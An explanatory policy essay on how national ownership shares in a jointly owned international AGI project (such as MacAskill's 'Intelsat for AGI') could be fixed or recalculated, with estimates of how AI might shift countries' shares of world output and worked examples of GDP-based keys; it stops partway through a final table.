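# Fixed or recalculated national shares in an international AI venture

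## What is an ownership key, and what does recalculating it change?

Several writers on AI policy have proposed that a group of states build advanced AI through an organisation they jointly own. The philosopher William MacAskill gives specific percentages in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which describes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither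 trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be split equally among those countries and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals to pay for successive training runs.

MacAskill expects many of these specifics to be wrong. He justifies the American majority on grounds of political feasibility, arguing that the United States dominates economically, politically and in AI, and would probably dominate anyway without a joint project. That judgement is about the present, and if the project succeeded, AI might multiply the economies of some members and leave others roughly where they were. The plan has no rule for whether the 52% and 15% shares should then stay fixed or change with the economies.

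An ownership key is the rule or formula that sets each member state's percentage share in a jointly owned body. A state's founding share is the percentage it receives when the body is set up. Recalculation means running the key again on new data and changing the shares to match.

### Votes, profits and capital

A share can carry votes in the body's decisions, a claim on its profits, and a duty to supply capital. Shareholders in an ordinary company have votes and a claim on profits, but can usually decline to put in more money. The founders in MacAskill's proposal would also have to supply capital in proportion to their equity.

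How much a government wants a larger share depends on which of these it has in mind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares four institutions for governing and developing AI, lists cost-sharing among the advantages of a US-led project with allies, and joint decision-making and benefit-sharing among the disadvantages. From the US government's perspective, including allies brings in capital but means giving them votes and claims on profits.

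An invented example shows how closely the three are linked. States A, B and C own a venture, and their shares follow gross domestic product (GDP), the output produced on each state's territory. State A's economy then doubles while the other two stay the same size. The venture earns $140 billion a year in profit and makes a $280 billion capital call, a demand that members pay in more money.

| | State A | State B | State C |
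|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, before → after ($ trillion) | 4 → 8 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 2.5 |
| Share and votes | 40% → 57.1% | 35% → 25% | 25% → 17.9% |
| Part of yearly profit ($ billion) | 56 → 80 | 49 → 35 | 35 → 25 |
| Part of the capital call ($ billion) | 112 → 160 | 98 → 70 | 70 → 50 |

Before the recalculation, B and C could together outvote A, but now A decides alone wherever a simple majority is enough. C's economy has not shrunk, yet C loses $10 billion a year in profit and much of its influence. In return, its capital bill falls by $20 billion.

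Recalculating shares is more awkward for money already paid in than for money still to be paid. Suppose the members had supplied the $280 billion at the start, on the old percentages. C paid in $70 billion, but the recalculation leaves it with a stake worth $50 billion at cost. B loses $28 billion in the same way, and A gains $48 billion without paying anybody. If the venture is by then worth ten times what it cost, A's gain is $480 billion. A treaty that recalculates shares therefore has to either settle whether the gainers compensate the losers, and at what price, or apply the new key only to capital that members pay in afterwards.

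The treaty can also separate votes, profits and the duty to invest. Under MacAskill's plan, companies that buy equity receive profits but no votes, and countries in good standing receive equity with no stated duty to invest. The World Bank's investment guarantee agency, MIGA, adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals, whatever capital each group holds.

Separating votes, profit claims and capital duties also creates problems. If the three states froze their votes at the founding percentages and recalculated the rest, A would supply 57% of new capital while B and C, with 60% of the votes, decided how to spend it. If they froze the profit claims and recalculated only the capital duty, A would have good reason to refuse the next capital call. It would earn $56 billion a year on a payment of $160 billion, a return of 35%, while B and C each earned 70%.

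Control can shift even when nobody's share changes. Only countries may vote in MacAskill's organisation. If companies bought the whole 23% and their equity was not counted, the United States would cast 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%. That is just over the two-thirds majority he requires for major decisions, although he would also require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Recalculation could also affect board seats, which go to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight smaller founders split the 15% evenly, each would have about 1.9% and would lose its seat if a recalculation halved its share.

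### What the key measures

The example used a GDP key, which gives each state a share in proportion to its GDP. A contribution key gives each state a share in proportion to what it has paid or supplied. The choice matters because AI could greatly enlarge a state's economy without the state contributing more to the venture. That growth would raise the state's share under a GDP key but not under a contribution key.

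International bodies use versions of both. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review done in about twenty hours, describes the formula used by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress. The formula combines a country's GDP, its openness to trade and payments, the variability of its receipts and capital flows, and its reserves. ITER, the international project to develop fusion power, weights votes by contributions, which gives the European Union about 45% and each other member about 10%.

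Both measures are less objective than they sound. The IMF's GDP figure gives 60% weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40% to GDP at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries. A different mix would produce different shares. Measuring contributions requires someone to price whatever members supply in kind. A footnote in MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), a copy of his plan, raises the possibility that Taiwan could get equity at a reduced rate in exchange for providing chip factories. The members would have to decide how large that discount should be, since no formula can settle it.

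Some keys don't measure anything. Under the Treaty of Nice, for example, the member states of the European Union negotiated their voting weights in the Council. MacAskill's 52% is also this kind of number. It isn't based on GDP or payments; the share determines the payments, which is the reverse of a contribution key. There is no formula to run again, so before recalculating the 52%, the members would have to agree on what it had stood for: the American part of the founders' output, the American lead in AI, or just what it took to get the United States to join. Each answer would give a different new figure.

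Where a formula exists, a state's actual share can still differ from its calculated share, which is the share the formula implies it should hold. In the example, A's calculated share rises to 57.1% when its economy doubles, but its actual share stays at 40% until the rules or the other members allow it to change.

### How shares can change

The simplest option is to fix shares permanently. Each member then knows what it owns and cannot lose it to another member's growth, but thirty years later the percentages may no longer reflect members' wealth or effort. Amending the treaty could still change fixed shares. Amendments to MacAskill's treaty would need two thirds of the votes. The United States could block any amendment by itself, and the nine founders together would hold 67%, just enough to change the shares over every other member's objections.

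Under automatic recalculation, the secretariat enters new data into a formula at set intervals, such as every five years, and the shares change without a vote. The members therefore leave control of the venture to chance, because it depends on how the economy changes the statistic they picked.

Many governments would want a say before that happened, and a periodic review gives them one. Members vote on whether to adopt the shares the formula produces. The states that stand to lose may not agree. As Forethought notes, the IMF requires 85% of votes to change its quotas, the figures that determine members' votes, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block a change alone. ITER requires unanimity to change how members split its costs. Under an 85% rule, each of the three states in the example would have a veto, so a change would pass only if C voted for its own loss of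 $10 billion a year.

Founders in a hurry can postpone the argument over shares by signing temporary terms and setting a date to renegotiate them. Intelsat's founders did this, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and MacAskill's draft treaty would do the same. The shares then depend on which states have more bargaining power on that date. The venture's AI might itself change which states are powerful, so postponing the decision leaves a major question open.

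Members can also sell their shares instead of having a formula reallocate them. Ownership then depends on which members have money, and which need it, when shares come up for sale. A member that had grown rich from AI could buy up the stakes of members that had not.

These regimes are easy to combine, and MacAskill's plan contains most of them. The founders' 67% is fixed unless the members amend the treaty, the 23% is for sale, and the whole arrangement is temporary. The 10% for countries in good standing comes closest to automatic recalculation, at least on a natural reading of the plan. If 100 countries qualify, each gets 0.05% of the project from the half that is divided equally; if 150 qualify, each gets 0.033%. This 10% is also the part of the equity that depends least on economic size.

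### No such venture exists

No group of states yet owns an AI venture of the kind MacAskill describes. The closest real case is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, its laboratory will be a non-profit company with a consortium of states as its shareholder. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years. The launch document does not specify how they would divide those hours. If they adopt a key, it will probably govern only votes and contributions, because the laboratory will be a non-profit.

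Project Tapestry, a consortium that the AI Alliance (2026) is promoting, pools data, talent, computing power and funding across several countries. Each participant keeps control of its own data, the models it derives from the common work, and how it uses them, so Tapestry is closer to a research partnership than to a jointly owned firm. Evidence on what happens to shares in an AI venture therefore has to come from proposals, arithmetic, economic forecasts and the record of other international bodies.

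Writing on how to share the benefits of AI rarely deals with how shares should change over time. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two main routes for sharing financial proceeds across borders, one of which is for companies to distribute the money themselves. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, for example, AI developers would commit in advance to donate a meaningful part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a related structure, which capped investors' returns and directed the excess to a non-profit.

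The other route is through public institutions. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, though Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Developers and leading AI states could pay into a multilateral fund that makes grants. A group of governments could also buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally, a multilateral version of the AI Growth Bond from an earlier proposal.

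Nearly all of this concerns how large the proceeds would be and who would provide them. Some of the options are designed to grow with AI. Windfall donations rise with profits, and a fund that holds AI shares gains value as AI companies do. Dennis and colleagues count the fund's growth as an advantage, because payouts would be largest when AI was causing the most disruption. But states would still need a key to divide the proceeds. Dennis and colleagues ask whether every state should get an equal share of the redistributed profits or equity, and whether the least developed should get more or get it sooner, but they leave both questions open. They also say it is uncertain when redistribution should begin and how much of it would be best. Their chapters on financial proceeds, challenges and next steps do not discuss what should happen to a state's share after the state receives it.

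## How far could AI shift national shares of measured world output?

If AI raises productivity as earlier technologies did, national shares of world output will probably move by one or two percentage points in a decade. If it comes to do most of the work that people do now, shares could move by tens of percentage points, depending on how quickly the technology spreads beyond the leading country. Economists have modelled the first case region by region, but the evidence on the second consists of scenarios and simple arithmetic.

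### If AI brings ordinary productivity gains

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, estimate how AI would change GDP in eight groups of countries over ten years. They begin with total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They take the gain that AI brings to TFP in a benchmark country and scale it for every other region:

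TFP gain in a region = benchmark gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark's preparedness × exposure) × region's access

Exposure is the share of workers whose occupations overlap with AI's abilities more than the median occupation does. In sectors that mostly serve the home market, such as health, education and construction, exposure is 67% in the United States and 43% in China. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, China 0.64 and Bangladesh 0.38. Access is the availability of chips, data and models. In the main scenarios, Cerutti and colleagues set it at 1 everywhere, which assumes no country has trouble getting the technology.

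The size of the benchmark gain is very uncertain. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American TFP by about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel have a median estimate of 6.8%. They disagree mainly about what share of tasks firms will find it profitable to hand to AI. Acemoglu assumes 4.6%, and Aghion and Bunel's assumptions imply about 30%. Cerutti and colleagues use US gains of 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high case, which they enter into the IMF's model of the world economy. In that model, firms respond to higher productivity by investing more, so GDP rises more than TFP.

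The table gives their results for the high case. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that only AI changes any region's share.

| | Share of world GDP at the start | GDP gain from AI after ten years | Implied share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | 25.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% | 17.5% |
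| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia, Russia | 8.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 2.2% | 5.4% |

American GDP gains twice as much as that of low-income countries, which is why the paper warns of widening inequality. But a country's share of world output rises only if its GDP grows faster than the world's, and American GDP outgrows the world's by only about 1.2% over the whole decade. The American share therefore rises by 0.3 percentage points. In the low case, where American GDP gains 1.8%, the share rises by 0.1 points.

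Restricting access to AI doesn't change national shares much. In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues suppose that export controls and shortages halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. GDP gains in those countries fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American share rises by roughly a third of a percentage point.

Ordinary differences in growth have moved shares much faster than this. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reports that the EU's share of world GDP at purchasing power parity fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. That is nearly three percentage points a decade, about ten times the American gain in the high case.

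The Council collects others' estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP, which range from about 1% to 45%, but makes no country-by-country forecast. The lowest estimates are from Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide after ten years, and PricewaterhouseCoopers between 1% and 15%. Aldasoro and colleagues, in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, expect 20% to 45% for the United States. For comparison, the Council cites an estimate that the whole IT revolution raised American GDP by about 14%.

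These estimates can test how much the small shift in the table depends on the IMF staff's modest assumptions. Suppose American GDP gains the full 45%. If the other regions' gains keep the same ratio to the American gain as in the table, the American share rises to about 27%. If no other country gains anything, the American share rises to about 33%. That is very unlikely, since AI companies sell their services abroad. So in these estimates, the American share depends more on how evenly AI spreads than on how productive it is.

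The model's ranking could also be wrong, particularly for China. The model measures exposure to AI through jobs, and Chinese manufacturing has relatively few of the jobs that language models affect. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that AI might improve robots and machines more than this measure suggests. In that case, China's share could rise instead of falling slightly, as it does in the model.

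### If AI is transformative

All the estimates above assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The Council of Economic Advisers does not cover artificial general intelligence, except to cite the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2001 model, Hanson found that if machines could do every human task, the economy could grow by 45% or more a year, doubling output in less than two years.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on transformative AI that the IMF held with the University of Virginia in December 2025. Around 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed two scenarios in which AI can perform a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow its adoption. In the other, it spreads rapidly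 through the whole economy.

Participants expected advanced economies to gain disproportionately in both scenarios, the United States most of all because the largest AI companies are American. They expected poorer countries to grow too, but by less. These are the judgements of a group of experts over two days, with no GDP figures for individual countries, so they indicate the direction of the change but are little guide to its size.

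If a country starts with 25% of world output and AI raises its growth to 10% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, its share reaches 39% after ten years. At Hanson's 45% annual growth, its share reaches about 65% after five years and 91% after ten. Hanson's figure applies to a world economy, so using it for one country alone is an extreme case.

There are two reasons to doubt that any country would stay ahead for so long. One is that the technology spreads. The Council reports that Microsoft found seven countries with a model among the world's top 200, and put the last of them, Israel, just 11 months behind the American frontier. An 11-month lead matters little when growth is 3% a year, but at 45% a year it would make the leader about 40% larger than an otherwise equal follower. The leader would stay that much larger even if the follower then grew just as fast.

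The other reason is that automation runs into bottlenecks. Speakers at the IMF workshop pointed to electricity, data centres, and tasks that need a person physically present. If those remain scarce, even very high productivity in the automated tasks adds only modestly to total output. Barhoumi and colleagues summarise one analysis that splits the economy into work people can do remotely and work they must do in person. In that analysis, growth would eventually level off unless the physical part of the economy changed too. Bottlenecks would hold back the leading country first, though they would also enrich whichever countries supply the scarce inputs.

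### What the investment boom is doing now

So far the countries gaining most visibly from AI include many that make the equipment for it. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) found that demand for AI was helping economies integrated into the global technology supply chain, while the shock of war weighed on energy importers. The National's *AI investment boom offsets energy shock to keep global growth at 3%* (2026) reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, gave estimates for Asia at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. She said the boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in the region's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones.

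These numbers are large compared with the model's, which in the high case gives the United States a gain of 5.4% over ten years, or about half a point a year. The building boom may therefore be adding as much to growth in South Korea or Taiwan as AI's productivity effect would add in the United States. The boom's effect probably won't last as long, because demand for chips and servers will fall when companies stop building, whereas a productivity gain stays. Georgieva herself warned in Singapore the week before that disappointing AI earnings could cause a far-reaching financial shock.

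She worries that poorer countries have no part in the boom. KSAT's *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (2026) quotes her Singapore speech, in which she called AI "rapidly becoming a key driver of countries' relative fortunes". Seven of the ten leading countries in AI-related trade are in the Asia-Pacific region. Business Standard's *World faces risk cocktail from AI, oil and debt* quotes her as saying that growth in that trade "largely bypasses most others", while the demand for energy raises prices for everyone.

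On 14 October, she told journalists in Bangkok that the pace of AI development could widen the gap between advanced and developing economies, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). She linked the danger to a sharp fall in development aid and urged members to honour their pledges to the IMF fund that lends cheaply to low-income countries. She didn't estimate how far AI alone would shift any country's share of world output.

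### Why some countries could pull ahead

Countries that own the models and chips collect income from users in other countries. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, based on data covering only 10% to 20% of the world total. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs much less, which favours a few large firms. If those firms can keep prices well above cost, their shareholders will receive much of the benefit of AI in Brazil or Kenya.

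In the model used by Cerutti and colleagues, no region owns firms in another, so their estimates leave out profits that American shareholders receive when an American company's foreign subsidiary sells to foreign customers. Every region in the model gains from its own use of AI, by an amount that depends on its exposure and preparedness. Actual incomes could diverge more than the estimates in the table if owners take much of the gain.

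Investment could reinforce the lead. According to the Council, private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese AI. These figures exaggerate the gap because China relies more on public money, with government AI spending estimated at $56 billion for 2025. Participants in the IMF workshop expected capital to move to countries with reliable energy, clear regulation, favourable taxes and access to data, and out of countries without them. That capital wouldn't necessarily go to the United States. Saudi Arabia has set up an AI company with a $10 billion venture fund, and the United Arab Emirates is building data centres with OpenAI and Nvidia.

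The third danger is to countries that have grown by exporting goods made with cheap labour. If robots become cheaper than workers in Vietnam or Bangladesh, companies have less reason to manufacture there and may move factories back to richer countries. Barhoumi and colleagues note that the timing depends on the price of the robots. Alonso and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on robotics, found that output in developing countries could decline, especially if robots replaced unskilled workers. By contrast, GDP rises in every row of the table above. A country whose output falls loses share even if the leading countries gain little.

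The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) sees the same risk because countries are unequally placed to benefit from AI. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, said in Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) that AI was beginning an era of rising inequality between countries after 50 years of convergence. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says gaps could grow if governments don't act.

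### Why others could keep up

A country can benefit from AI without building it, and using AI is becoming very cheap. The Council cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If competition keeps prices close to cost, most of the gain goes to the firms and people using AI, wherever they live. Whether countries converge or diverge therefore depends heavily on profit margins on AI.

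Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, limit that margin. They also let a hospital or a bank use AI without paying a licence fee abroad, although it still needs computers to run the model. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba narrowed the gap with American companies despite export controls on chips, partly through cheaper training methods. Cerutti and colleagues see this as reason for some optimism about countries that lag behind. They compare it with M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system, which spread to people who had never lived near a bank branch.

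Adoption has been fast in much of the developing world. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. According to World Bank figures cited by the Council, middle-income economies accounted for half of global use in 2024, more than would be expected from the size of their economies.

The outlook for the poorest countries is much worse in the same sources. Two-thirds of people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries. Low-income economies accounted for less than 1% of global use in 2024, partly because they lack electricity. AI adoption may therefore help India or Brazil catch up with richer countries, but it may not do so for Chad.

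Cerutti and colleagues ran a scenario in which every emerging and low-income region became as well prepared for AI as the best country in its group. Emerging Asia, for example, rose from 0.50 to 0.63 on the preparedness index. Poorer regions gained more than they did without this improvement, but significant inequality remained because their workers still had fewer of the jobs in which AI is useful.

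### Whose accounts record the income

The same AI income can count toward different countries depending on the statistic. GDP counts output where it is produced, while gross national income (GNI) counts income where its recipients live. GNI equals GDP plus income from abroad, such as dividends and interest, minus income paid to foreigners.

Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia that adds $10 billion a year to output, of which $2 billion goes to Malaysian workers and the Malaysian government and $8 billion is profit. Leaving depreciation aside, Malaysian GDP rises by $10 billion and Malaysian GNI by $2 billion. The $8 billion profit counts towards American GNI but not American GDP. AI can therefore shift shares of world GDP towards the countries that host it and shares of world GNI towards the countries that own it.

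A jointly owned venture would create the same discrepancy. If the project in MacAskill's plan did most of its work in the United States, its output would count towards American GDP. Dividends it paid to the Japanese government would count towards Japan's GNI but not its GDP.

Comparing countries also requires converting their currencies, either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. Poorer countries look larger at purchasing power parity because their services are cheap. The choice of conversion can affect national shares more than a decade of AI does. The Council puts the EU's share of world GDP at 14% at purchasing power parity, whereas the EU and Switzerland together have 18.2% in the IMF staff's model.

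AI could move a country's share of world output in different directions at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity. A country whose exporters become more productive usually sees its prices and wages rise relative to other countries'. Cerutti and colleagues expect the reverse from AI, because it would raise productivity most in American services that don't compete abroad, such as health care and education. Those services would become cheaper, and the dollar would lose some of its real value, particularly against the currencies of poorer countries. A fall of about 1.5% against the rest of the world would cancel the 0.3-point rise in the American share at market exchange rates. The rise would largely remain at purchasing power parity, which is meant to remove price differences between countries.

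Purchasing power parity relies on international price surveys that statisticians run only every few years, and they estimate the years in between. If AI cut the price of legal or medical advice by 90% between two surveys, and did so in some countries well before others, the estimates could be badly out of date.

### Output that disappears when prices fall

Falling prices can also reduce measured output, because GDP at current prices is price multiplied by quantity. Suppose a country's lawyers draft a million contracts a year at $1,000 each, which adds $1 billion to GDP if the lawyers buy nothing from other firms. AI then drafts 20 million contracts at $1 each. People have 20 times as many contracts, but the contribution to GDP has fallen to $20 million. If they use a free model on computers they already own, the contracts may add almost nothing to GDP.

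Statisticians deal with this inside one country by calculating real GDP, which removes price changes and should show the increase in quantity. To do this, they have to measure the price of a contract of constant quality, which is difficult when the service is changing. Real GDP also doesn't help much with shares of world output at market exchange rates, because those shares use each year's current prices.

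The clients save $980 million on contracts and spend it on something else, so total GDP need not fall. But the spending moves towards things that AI has not made cheap, such as land, energy, chips and in-person work. Countries that sell those could gain measured output from productivity improvements elsewhere. The present prosperity of Asian equipment makers is a mild example. If AI did most office work almost for free, the country that used it best could have a shrinking share of measured world output even though its people had more of nearly everything.

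### Ireland and the European Central Bank

Ireland shows how far corporate bookkeeping can move a national share. The European Central Bank (ECB) divides its capital among the national central banks using a key that weights population and GDP equally and is updated every five years. In the January 2024 update, the Central Bank of Ireland's share rose 29%, from 1.3772% to 1.7811% (ECB, 2023). That rise of 0.40 percentage points was the largest of any member, ahead of Germany's 0.34.

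Very little of this increase came from population. Irish censuses counted 4.76 million people in 2016 and 5.15 million in 2022, in an EU of roughly 445 million, so Ireland's share of the EU's population rose from about 1.07% to 1.15%. Population is half of the key, so this accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.40 points, and GDP accounts for the other 0.36. The key implies that Ireland's share of EU GDP rose from about 1.7% to about 2.4%.

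That rise came partly from growth in Ireland's own economy and partly from the profits of foreign multinationals. Many American technology and drug companies hold patents, software and other intellectual property in Irish subsidiaries, partly because Irish taxes on profits are low. When a subsidiary owns the rights to a product, the profit from selling it can count as Irish output even if a contractor abroad makes it and customers elsewhere buy it. In 2015 several companies moved large intellectual property assets to Ireland, and the first official estimate of Ireland's GDP growth that year was 26%.

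Switching from GDP to GNI removes only some of this distortion. Suppose an American company's subsidiary earns €100 million in Ireland from a patent that loses €60 million in value over the year. The remaining €40 million is profit belonging to the American parent. Leaving tax aside, Irish GDP rises by €100 million. GNI excludes the parent's €40 million profit but includes the other €60 million, because it is measured before subtracting depreciation. Irish GNI therefore rises by €60 million, even though Irish residents have received nothing.

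Ireland's Central Statistics Office therefore introduced modified GNI (GNI*) in 2017. It starts from GNI and subtracts the depreciation of intellectual property that foreign companies have brought into the country, which brings the figure in the example to zero. It also subtracts the depreciation of aircraft that leasing companies own in Ireland and rent out around the world, and the undistributed profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland while their shareholders remain abroad. GNI* still includes the wages and taxes that multinationals pay in Ireland, because Irish residents receive them.

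The 0.36 points can be split using modified GNI, which was roughly 70% of Irish GDP in the first half of the 2010s and roughly 60% in the second half. If the ECB had used modified GNI instead of GDP for Ireland, the economic half of the key would have added about 0.13 points. So of the 0.40-point rise, about 0.04 came from population, 0.13 from growth in Irish residents' income, and 0.23, a little over half, from activity that modified GNI excludes, mostly multinationals' profits and assets. Because the ratios are approximate, the true split could differ by a few hundredths of a point.

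AI companies could produce the same effect on a larger scale. A model's weights are intellectual property, and a company can assign the rights to a subsidiary without moving any engineers or data centres. Models also go out of date quickly, so much of the income from one would cover depreciation, which ordinary GNI does not subtract. If an American company licensed its models to the world from Dublin, American GDP would be lower and Irish GDP higher, by amounts that depended on tax planning. The distortion might be a fraction of a percent of GDP for the United States, but in a country of Ireland's size, one transfer could change GDP by more than all of AI's effects on the productivity of the country's own workers.

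## How would a key based on GDP move, and would it widen the gap between states?

A GDP key moves ownership towards whichever member's economy grows fastest. If AI made one member grow by 10% a year while the others grew at ordinary rates, a member that began with 30% of the venture would hold most of it within thirteen years. Even so, a key strictly proportional to GDP would not make unequal states more unequal in relative terms, although profits, data centres and votes could still do so.

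### Three members over twenty years

In this illustrative example, members A, B and C together have a billion people and produce $10 trillion a year. A is small and rich, and it captures most of the growth from AI. Populations, prices and exchange rates stay constant, and the members recalculate their shares every year.

| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 5% | 35% | 60% |
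| Growth per year | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Output at founding ($ trillion) | 3.0 (30%) | 4.5 (45%) | 2.5 (25%) |
| Output after ten years | 7.8 (46%) | 6.0 (36%) | 3.0 (18%) |
| Output after twenty years | 20.2 (63%) | 8.1 (25%) | 3.7 (12%) |

Each member's share next year is its output after growth divided by the new total. In the first year A's output rises to $3.3 trillion, B's to $4.635 trillion and C's to $2.55 trillion. The total is $10.485 trillion, so A's share is 3.3 ÷ 10.485, or 31.5%. Repeating this for twenty years gives the bottom row. A overtakes B in year 7 and passes half in year 13, when it reaches 51.3%. After twenty years B's economy has grown by 81% and C's by 49%, but each has lost roughly half its share.

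The result is very sensitive to A's growth rate, as the next table shows. B and C grow at 3% and 2% throughout.

| A's growth per year | A's share after 10 years | A's share after 20 years | Year in which A passes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 31% | never |
| 5% | 35% | 40% | 38 |
| 7% | 39% | 50% (just under half) | 21 |
| 10% | 46% | 63% | 13 |
| 15% | 57% | 81% | 8 |
| 20% | 67% | 91% | 6 |

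At 3% growth, A's share never exceeds 40%, because B grows just as fast and stays one and a half times as large. The modest AI gains in the IMF staff's model would leave A near the top of this table. A would reach the bottom half only with something like transformative AI.

A's share also depends on how long the boom lasts. If A grew by 10% a year for ten years and then went back to 3%, its share in year 20 would be 47% instead of 63%.

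Formulas in use also react more slowly than the one in the example. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) explains that the IMF's formula uses a three-year average of GDP and gives GDP only half the weight. The other half is split between openness (30%), the variability of receipts and capital flows (15%), and reserves (5%). Averaging A's GDP over three years would delay its majority by only one year, to year 14. Recalculating every five years would delay it to year 15, but A's share would then jump from 46% to 55%.

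### Profits in proportion to income

A's economic growth makes the members more unequal whether or not they own a venture together. At founding, output per person is $60,000 in A and about $4,200 in C, a ratio of 14 to 1. After twenty years, it is about $404,000 in A and $6,200 in C, a ratio of 65 to 1. The objection to the GDP key is that it widens this gap further by giving A a growing share of the venture's profits.

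Call a member's income from outside the venture Yᵢ, the members' combined income Y, and the venture's profits D. Under a proportional key the member receives D × Yᵢ/Y, so its income becomes

Yᵢ + D × Yᵢ/Y = Yᵢ(1 + D/Y)

The factor in brackets is the same for every member. If profits equal a tenth of combined income, everyone's income rises by 10%, and A is still as many times richer than C as before. If incomes diverge for other reasons, profit shares diverge with them, but the key doesn't widen the relative gap further.

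This is a standard result about taxes and benefits. Enami, Lustig and Aranda (2017) explain in *Analytic Foundations* that a transfer makes incomes more equal when it is spread more equally than the incomes it is added to. A transfer or tax in exact proportion to income leaves relative inequality unchanged. The tax result matters here because members also pay in. If A has 63% of the income and supplies 63% of a capital call, the payment is neutral too.

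The gap still widens in dollars. In year 20 the profits would be $3.2 trillion, or about $40,000 for each person in A and $620 for each person in C. Many people would hesitate to call that neutral. *Tax Progressivity and Social Welfare with a Continuum of Inequality Views* (Ledić, Rubil and Urban, 2021) describes the relative view, on which inequality stays the same if everyone's income is multiplied by the same number. On the absolute view, it stays the same if everyone gets the same extra amount. Intermediate positions mix the two. Someone with the absolute view would regard an equal payment of $3,200 per person as neutral and the GDP key as strongly unequal.

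A GDP key widens the gap between states in dollars but not as a ratio. Which measure matters depends on how the money is used. The dollar gap is probably the better guide when a state wants to buy a fixed quantity of chips or outbid another state for a power station.

The IMF ran something close to a test in August 2021, when it created $650 billion of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for currency, and divided them in proportion to quotas. Most went to advanced economies. Low-income countries received less than 4% of the total, but according to the IMF's *2021 Special Drawing Rights Allocation* (2023), they received more relative to their GDP than emerging or advanced economies did. The National's *IMF says its 2021 allocation of 650bn in funds helped* (2023) puts their part at about $21 billion, and as much as 6% of GDP in some countries. The allocation therefore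 narrowed the gap between states in relative terms, because quotas are spread more equally than GDP.

Critics have still called the allocation unfair. ActionAid USA's *The SDRs Playbook* describes "a fundamental inequity", since less than half the money reached low- and middle-income countries, while the rich countries that got most of it had little use for it. This objection is about need, which no key based on economic size is designed to measure. The comparison with dividends is also imperfect, because a country pays interest on the special drawing rights it spends, which makes them closer to a cheap credit line than to income.

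### When a key does amplify, and when it equalises

Suppose shares are proportional to Yᵢ raised to a power a. The neutral key is the case a = 1, which is the ordinary GDP key. For any a, each member's profit as a percentage of its own income is proportional to Yᵢ raised to the power a − 1. This percentage rises with income when a is above 1, so the key amplifies, and falls with income when a is below 1, so the key equalises.

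The table applies the rule to year 20, when A has 63% of income, B 25% and C 12%, and profits equal a tenth of total income. Before any profits, A's income is 5.4 times C's.

| Key | Shares of A / B / C | Profit as a percentage of own income, A / B / C | A's income as a multiple of C's, after profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 75 / 19 / 6 | 12 / 8 / 5 | 5.8 |
| a = 1 (GDP key) | 63 / 25 / 12 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 5.4 |
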